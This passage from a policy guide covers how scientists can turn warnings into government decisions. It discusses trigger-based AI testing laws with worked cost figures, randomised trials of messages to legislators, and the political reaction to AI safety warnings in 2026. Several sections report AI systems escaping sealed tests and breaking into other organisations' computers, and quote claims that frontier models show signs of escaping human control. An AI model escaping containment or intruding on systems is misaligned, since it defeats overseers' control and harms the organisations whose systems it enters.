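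The work that displaced pandemic planning was also a response to a warning. Officials feared food and medicine shortages if Britain left the European Union without a deal, but it left with one. If the shortages had come and the virus had not, an inquiry might have criticised ministers for spending too much time on flu. The effort was not entirely wasted. A minister told Hallett that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic.

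One way to guard against hindsight is to ask what other people did with the same information at the time. South Korea's work on tests shows that a government could reasonably have acted in January, without knowing how the epidemic would unfold. Another is to ask whether a step would have been worth taking at the odds people gave then. More testing capacity was cheap enough to be worthwhile in February, even for a minister who thought a severe epidemic unlikely, but a national lockdown probably would not have been justified that month. By these standards, Britain's slowness is fairly easy to excuse in January, much harder to excuse in February, and hardly excusable in the autumn.

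### Five things to settle before the meeting

The history suggests that a scientist who wants a warning to lead to a decision should be able to state five things before seeing the minister.

1. The decision. "Improve preparedness" is an aim that every minister can agree with and none can sign. "Add these two clauses to the bill" is a decision.
2. Its owner. One named person must have the power to take it. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had two chairs from two departments and reported to a committee that had stopped meeting.
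3. Its deadline and cost. The date should come from a real event, such as a budget or the last day for amendments. The cost should include the staff, and say which work they would have to drop.
4. The trigger for the next step. This is an observation, agreed in advance, that would lead to a stronger measure. It needs the baseline, named measurer and fixed threshold of any good near-term indicator.
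5. The cost of waiting. The minister should know what she could still do in a year's time and what would by then be too late.

Voters tend to reward relief more than preparation, so a public deadline may be the strongest pressure she feels to prepare.

These five points are an interpretation of case histories, and nobody has tested them together. Following them would improve the presentation of a bad proposal but not its substance.

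### A worked example

The scientist has been asking for a law that would let the AI institute test systems before release. Suppose the minister thinks the danger is real but won't spend $2 billion on testing yet. She has read about the break-outs of summer 2026, but her officials blame them on badly built tests rather than on the AI systems.

The scientist can turn that disagreement into a trigger for further action. The first step would require developers to report serious incidents and run their hacking tests in sealed environments that meet the institute's standard. This should stop the break-outs if careless testing was the whole problem. The second step would begin if an AI system still broke into someone else's computers when nobody intended it to, because careless testing could no longer be the explanation.

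| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Require incident reports within three days, and sealed hacking tests | Require the institute to test the most capable systems before release |
| Owner | Technology minister | Technology minister, after a finding by the head of the institute |
| Deadline | Amendment to the bill by 31 March | 30 days after the finding |
| Cost | $100 million over five years | $2 billion |
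| Trigger | None | One confirmed break-in, from a sealed test or in ordinary use, that nobody intended |

Parliament would pass both steps now and leave the second dormant. The head of the institute would have 14 days to decide whether an incident counts as a trigger. If it does, the minister would have to start the tests or explain to parliament in writing why not. After five years without a trigger, the power would lapse unless parliament renewed it, which protects developers from a permanent threat based on a feared incident that never happened.

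To estimate the cost of waiting, suppose she thinks the trigger has a 30% chance of occurring within five years. She puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 15% if the trigger occurs and 1% if it doesn't. Testing from the start would avert a tenth of that loss, or $100 billion. A dormant power that takes effect at the trigger would avert 80% as much, because some time is lost. Drafting a law only after the trigger would avert 20% as much, because passing it and hiring staff would take about three years.

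The expected benefit of the two-step plan is then 0.3 × 0.15 × $100 billion × 0.8, or $3.6 billion. The first step costs $0.1 billion and the second has an expected cost of 0.3 × $2 billion, or $0.6 billion, so the expected net gain is $2.9 billion. The table compares the plan with the alternatives, in billions of dollars, and shows the same calculation for a more sceptical minister who thinks the trigger is half as likely.

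| Plan | 30% chance of trigger | 15% chance of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, and legislate after an incident | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Report now, test if triggered | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Test from the start | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The worried minister should start testing at once, while the sceptical one should take the two steps. With these figures, testing at once becomes the better choice when the chance of danger is above about 22%. But both ministers would do far better taking the two steps than waiting, so they could agree on the amendment even if they disagree about the danger. All the numbers are invented, and the scientist should let the minister's officials put in their own.

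The scientist should point out that the two-step plan gives no protection against a disaster that comes without a smaller incident first. In the example, the chance of such a disaster is 1%, and someone who thinks it is much higher should argue for testing from the start.

### Triggers that come too late

Critics of this approach say that governments set triggers too late or ignore them, and there is some evidence for this. In 2017 the World Bank launched pandemic bonds, meant to pay poor countries quickly in an outbreak. The conditions for payment included a minimum number of deaths in a second country. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people without meeting the conditions. For Covid-19 the bonds paid out in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic.

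A trigger is useful only if the people responsible for it can tell in time when it has been reached. Britain's plan in early March 2020 also had a rough trigger, which was to bring in restrictions as the peak approached. But the country was testing so few people that it had only 39 official cases on 3 March, and nobody could tell how near the peak was.

Those who lose from an early response will usually push for a late trigger. Investors in pandemic bonds lost money when the bonds paid out, and AI developers would bear the burden of new tests. In the worked example, developers would also have a motive to hide the one incident that matters. The law should therefore count reports from staff and victims, and let the institute inspect developers' records. Some incidents could still stay hidden, because victims don't always notice a break-in.

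Triggers can also work. In July 2020 the United Nations released about $5 million for Bangladesh when a flood forecast passed an agreed level, before the rivers peaked. UN agencies had already decided who would get the money and how it would be used. The sum was small and a false alarm would have done little harm, so this is only modest evidence that governments would act as promptly when the response is expensive and powerful companies oppose it.

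Policymakers can often set an earlier trigger by tying it to a less drastic step. A minister may refuse to delay a product launch because of a single break-in, but agree that one break-in should bring inspectors into the company within a week. Before accepting a trigger, she should also check whether past events would have set it off. The incidents of summer 2026 would not have set off the trigger in the example, because no standard for sealed tests existed. If she thinks those incidents were already serious enough, she should skip the first step.

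No trigger can force a minister to act, and parliament can always repeal the law, but a trigger can require her to give a reason for not acting. After Cygnus, nobody had to explain to parliament why the lessons had not been fully applied. Hallett wants governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months, and within six months a plan stating who will do what. If a minister must sign a public statement that the threshold has been crossed and that she has chosen to do nothing, she may still do nothing, but she can't later say she thought the matter was being dealt with.

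## Testing a message and judging whether a warning changed anything

A scientist who has settled the wording of the note, the law to request and the trigger for a stronger one still doesn't know whether the note will work. Sometimes the scientist can find out beforehand by testing different versions on people chosen at random. Working out afterwards what a warning changed is much harder, as Washington's reaction to the warnings of September 2026 shows.

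### How to set up a test

Suppose a campaign group wants to know whether legislators respond better to a warning that opens with AI breaking into hospital networks or one that opens with extinction. It should randomly choose which legislators get each version, rather than sending the hospital version to those who care about health.

Comparing the two versions shows only which does better. The group also has to send some legislators nothing to find out whether either version is better than no message. But any letter reminds its reader that the group exists, so other legislators should get a message of the same length about something unrelated, such as rural broadband. The results might look like this, with invented figures.

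| What legislators received | Share who raised AI testing in committee within three months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| A message about broadband | 5% |
| A warning that opens with extinction | 6% |
| A warning that opens with hospitals | 9% |

The hospital version did five points better than sending no message. One of those points seems to come from hearing from the group at all, and the other four from the message's content.

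Comparing the effect of sending a warning with sending nothing requires an outcome that can be measured in both groups, such as asking a question in committee or voting. Clicks on an emailed link don't work, because legislators who weren't sent the email can't click on it. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico's voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who got the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The message was news about voters rather than a warning, but the study shows that a trial can measure a message's effect on a legislator's decision.

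The group should also write down its main outcome and its method of analysis before sending anything. If it records ten independent outcomes and the message affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. A group that chooses its main outcome after seeing the results could therefore report a chance result as a success.

A test of a message should measure its effect again after a few months, since an effect that lasts a week is no use if the vote is months away. Some people will drop out of a survey over that time, and those the message annoyed will probably drop out first. Public records of policymakers' questions and votes avoid this problem because they don't depend on people continuing to respond.

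### How many legislators a test needs

The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

where *a* and *b* are the shares who respond in each group. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% test.

Suppose 10% of legislators open a link in an ordinary email, and a different message raises that to 13%. This is a 30% relative increase, the same as Schiff and Schiff found in their trial with state legislators. A test to detect it would need about 1,770 legislators in each group (7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009).

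Splitting the roughly 7,300 state legislators into six groups, as that trial did, leaves about 1,217 in each. That is too few, because comparing two of the groups would miss a real rise from 10% to 13% more than a third of the time. Combining the five groups that got a message and comparing them with the sixth raises the chance of detecting that rise to about 88%, but it shows only whether sending a message works, not which version to send. Testing two versions against one control would leave about 2,430 in each group, which is enough.

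The group size needed depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If only 2% open the link and the message raises this to 2.6%, also a 30% increase, each group needs about 9,800 people, which is more than the total number of legislators. The outcomes that matter most, such as sponsoring a bill, are usually rare.

Comparing two good messages is even harder. Detecting the difference between a 13% and a 14% response rate takes about 18,300 people in each group, and only tests on the public can be that large. But a scientist sending one note probably doesn't need to worry about a difference too small to detect in a test of every legislator in the country.

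Legislators also talk to one another, and if one forwards the hospital email to a colleague who was supposed to get nothing, the comparison becomes less reliable. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by giving every legislator in a state the same version, but legislators in one state tend to behave alike, so each adds less information. Even with a correlation of 0.01 between colleagues, 7,300 legislators in 50 states provide only about as much information as 3,000 independent ones.

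A scientist writing a note to one technology minister can't run a trial, but can ask half a dozen former officials to read the note for two minutes, then call them the next day and ask what the minister was supposed to do and by when. If most of them can't remember, the note needs rewriting. This tests only whether readers understand the note, but a minister who misunderstands it can hardly act on it.

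### Limits on experimenting with officials

Officials do public work, and an experiment can get in the way of it. Researchers should observe at least these limits.

- Every version has to be true. Researchers can change which harm comes first, but they can't invent an incident or inflate a probability to see what happens.
- The sender has to be real. In some well-known experiments researchers wrote to legislators as constituents who did not exist. Officials who discover this have a reason to distrust the next genuine letter.
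- The test should take little time. Two minutes from each of 7,300 legislators adds up to more than 240 hours.
- Researchers should publish totals and not names, because an opponent could use the fact that a legislator ignored a warning.
- They should not try to swing an election or a close vote for the sake of a study. The American Political Science Association's 2020 guidance asks researchers not to compromise political processes without the consent of the people directly involved.
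- An independent ethics board should review the plan, particularly if asking for consent beforehand would spoil the test. Researchers should then tell the officials about it afterwards.

A control group also poses a problem for people who believe their own warning, because they must leave some policymakers unwarned. They can reduce this problem by warning everyone in random order. For example, a randomly chosen half of the legislators could get the message this month, and the other half could serve as the control group until they get it three months later.

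### Signs that a warning changed something

A policymaker can reply courteously even when any of the four judgments has gone against the warning, so a warner needs better signs that it had an effect. The most informative signs are those that require the policymaker to give something up.

| Judgment | Weak sign | Stronger sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | She thanks the scientist | She asks about something the note left out |
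| Belief | She tells the scientist that the risk is serious | She repeats this to an audience that won't like it |
| Priority | She promises to return to it next session | She postpones something else to make room for it |
| Action | She commissions a review | An official gets the power or the money to do something new |

Even a strong sign of change doesn't show that the warning caused it, since the minister may have been about to make the same change anyway.

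### What happened in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on social media that he was leaving because the companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not have a plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

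Solender reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, and one Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote the following week on a narrow bill about data centres and showed no sign of planning anything broader on AI.

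On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes what party leaders did next. Johnson warned that the US would lose the race with China if Congress held an emergency session. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to make AI a priority but had not decided whether to back a select committee.

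The House had four working days left before a six-week break for the election on 3 November. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as something to deal with in 2027.

On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

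*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that Congress had produced by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced systems evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. None of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

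| Date | Event | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 September | Coxon's posts reach over 100 million people | Public attention |
| By 11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Attention, perhaps belief |
| 14 September | Schumer demands a classified briefing | Some priority for one party's leader |
| Mid-September | The Speaker plans a vote on data centres | Low priority for the majority |
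| 29 September | Executive order and voluntary accord | Action by the White House |
| Early December | Three bills, none of them law | Priority for their sponsors |
| 31 December | Companies' deadline for hiring auditors | Action, if they meet it |

The four judgments did not come in order. Trump had called the danger a hoax, but his administration acted three weeks after Coxon's posts, while many legislators who seemed to believe the warning could do nothing before the election. A government can act because it believes a warning, to calm people who believe it, or to make a stricter law seem unnecessary. The accord's *r*, as defined earlier, is still unknown, so a warner shouldn't count the accord as a success before learning what the auditors may inspect and what happens if they find something wrong.

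### What caused the reaction

Coxon's posts almost certainly determined when members of Congress demanded action. Members had had all summer to do so, and dozens did within three days of the posts. But other researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety in recent years without any comparable response, so a resignation isn't enough by itself. Coxon had given up equity, current employees publicly backed the resignation, and it followed a summer in which AI systems had broken into real companies.

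Those incidents had already had some effect, including the kill switch bill in July. The first version of the FRONTIER Act dates from 23 July, nearly seven weeks before Coxon's posts, and already included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, though none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Some of the bills under consideration in December therefore predate Coxon's posts and can't be credited to them.

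Looking at how the bills changed is more useful. In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In the meantime the FRONTIER Act lost its Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, at least formally. Coxon may have had little to do with either change. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January they will depend less on Republican votes to pass a bill, although the president could still veto it.

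The power to limit the pace of AI development is more likely to have resulted from the September warnings. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal with pacing directly, and Coxon and Amodei had warned about the speed of development. But the thousand employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for something similar in July, so their request is another possible explanation.

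The election gave members a reason to speak up in September whatever they believed. The bills got stronger after polling day, when interest should have faded if the election had been the only cause. This is not conclusive evidence of another cause, because the winners had gained the power to legislate and were already thinking about 2028. In early October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described many Democrats putting forward competing proposals in case they won.

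Public opinion doesn't explain the timing well, because a large majority of voters already wanted mandatory standards in June and opinion doesn't usually change in three days. Broad support may still have made it safe for nervous members to join in. New AI results are harder to rule out as an explanation. AI systems kept improving through the autumn, and METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed could have influenced the December bills more than anything Coxon wrote.

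### What Britain and China said in November

Other governments heard the same warnings without an American election approaching, which makes them a partial check on these explanations.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He quoted a four-page letter that the government's AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, and published the letter that afternoon. The institute wrote that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. It also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham evidently took the warning seriously despite the institute's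 stated uncertainty, though it may have helped that the warning came from his own experts.

Burnham also gave the committee his reasons, in unusual detail for a politician. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he cites the letter, conversations with the heads of AI companies and with other leaders, and a rise in cyberattacks. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His account is useful, but a prime minister has reasons to mention respectable influences and leave out others. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson also argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they answer honestly.

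Some dates help to check his account. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that does good. The letter may well have influenced these. It can't have influenced the £500 million that the Budget had already set aside for testing AI and for cyber defence, or Burnham's earlier promise, made in September, to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. On the scale of uptake, Britain has gone a long way on belief and priority, but it hasn't yet proposed a law that would bind the companies building the most capable systems.

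In China, official interest in loss of control came before Coxon. On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary on the attack on Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026). It treats loss of control as a real risk and compares the AI agents to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the September warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. But Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

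On 16 November *Qiushi* went further in an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown.

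The rest of the essay justifies that caution. The sentence about survival follows others on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and the author uses all of them to argue for international cooperation and against export controls. A government can repeat a warning almost word for word to support a policy it already had.

Britain made more checkable commitments than China, including a committee with a named chair and an international meeting with a date. Judged by language alone, China would seem to have taken the danger more seriously, because the *Qiushi* essay mentions a threat to human survival and the passages that Burnham read out from the letter do not.

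The July commentary shows that loss of control could reach official Chinese media without Coxon, and that the summer's incidents were probably enough. The comparison shows little else, because by November both governments had heard about the resignation, the incidents and the new results, and each was watching Washington.

### Why one episode can't separate the causes

To tell possible causes apart, we need cases where some were present and others absent. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and September 2026 is an example of only one, in which all five were present.

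Earlier events add a little evidence that the resignation and the incidents reinforced each other. Resignations without incidents drew small reactions, the July incidents without a resignation prompted a few bills, and the two together drew reactions from dozens of members of Congress. But AI had also become more capable and the election was closer by then, so this is only a reasonable guess. If the causes did work together, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the reaction was due to Coxon, because his posts might have done very little without the incidents, and the incidents alone had done little more.

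The next person to give a warning may copy the most visible part of the last one, the resignation. A researcher who gives up a career in 2027, hoping to repeat the events of that earlier September, could find that resigning mattered much less than what happened the summer before.

### Records that would help next time

Someone who gives a warning can make its effects much easier to judge by writing a few things down. Before sending the note, the scientist should record:

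- the exact text, the date, and the decision it asks for
- what the minister has already said and done about the subject
- who else is warning her, and what they want
- the chance that she will do it anyway, preferably as estimated by somebody outside the project.

Afterwards the scientist should keep the replies in their original words, note which questions the minister asked, and list whatever else happened that week. The scientist should also check again after three months and after a year, and search the minister's speeches and drafts for phrases from the note. The record should include people who refused a meeting. The British institute's letter is a good model for part of this, because anyone can compare its date and wording with what the prime minister did before and after it.

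People are most likely to skip the entry that estimates what would have happened anyway, but these estimates become useful when there are many of them. Suppose campaigners send 20 notes, and an outsider gives each request a 10% chance of succeeding without a note. About two requests should succeed anyway. Six or more would succeed by luck only about 1% of the time, so six successes would be decent evidence that the notes worked, provided the outsider's estimates were not too low and no larger event helped all 20 requests at once.

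A group that plans to brief 40 legislators can better judge the briefing's effect by drawing lots to decide who is briefed first. If an AI system attacks a hospital after the first 20 briefings, all 40 legislators will hear about it but only half will have been briefed, so the attack alone can't explain a difference between the halves. With 20 people on each side, the group could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Several groups that asked the same questions and pooled their answers could detect a smaller difference.
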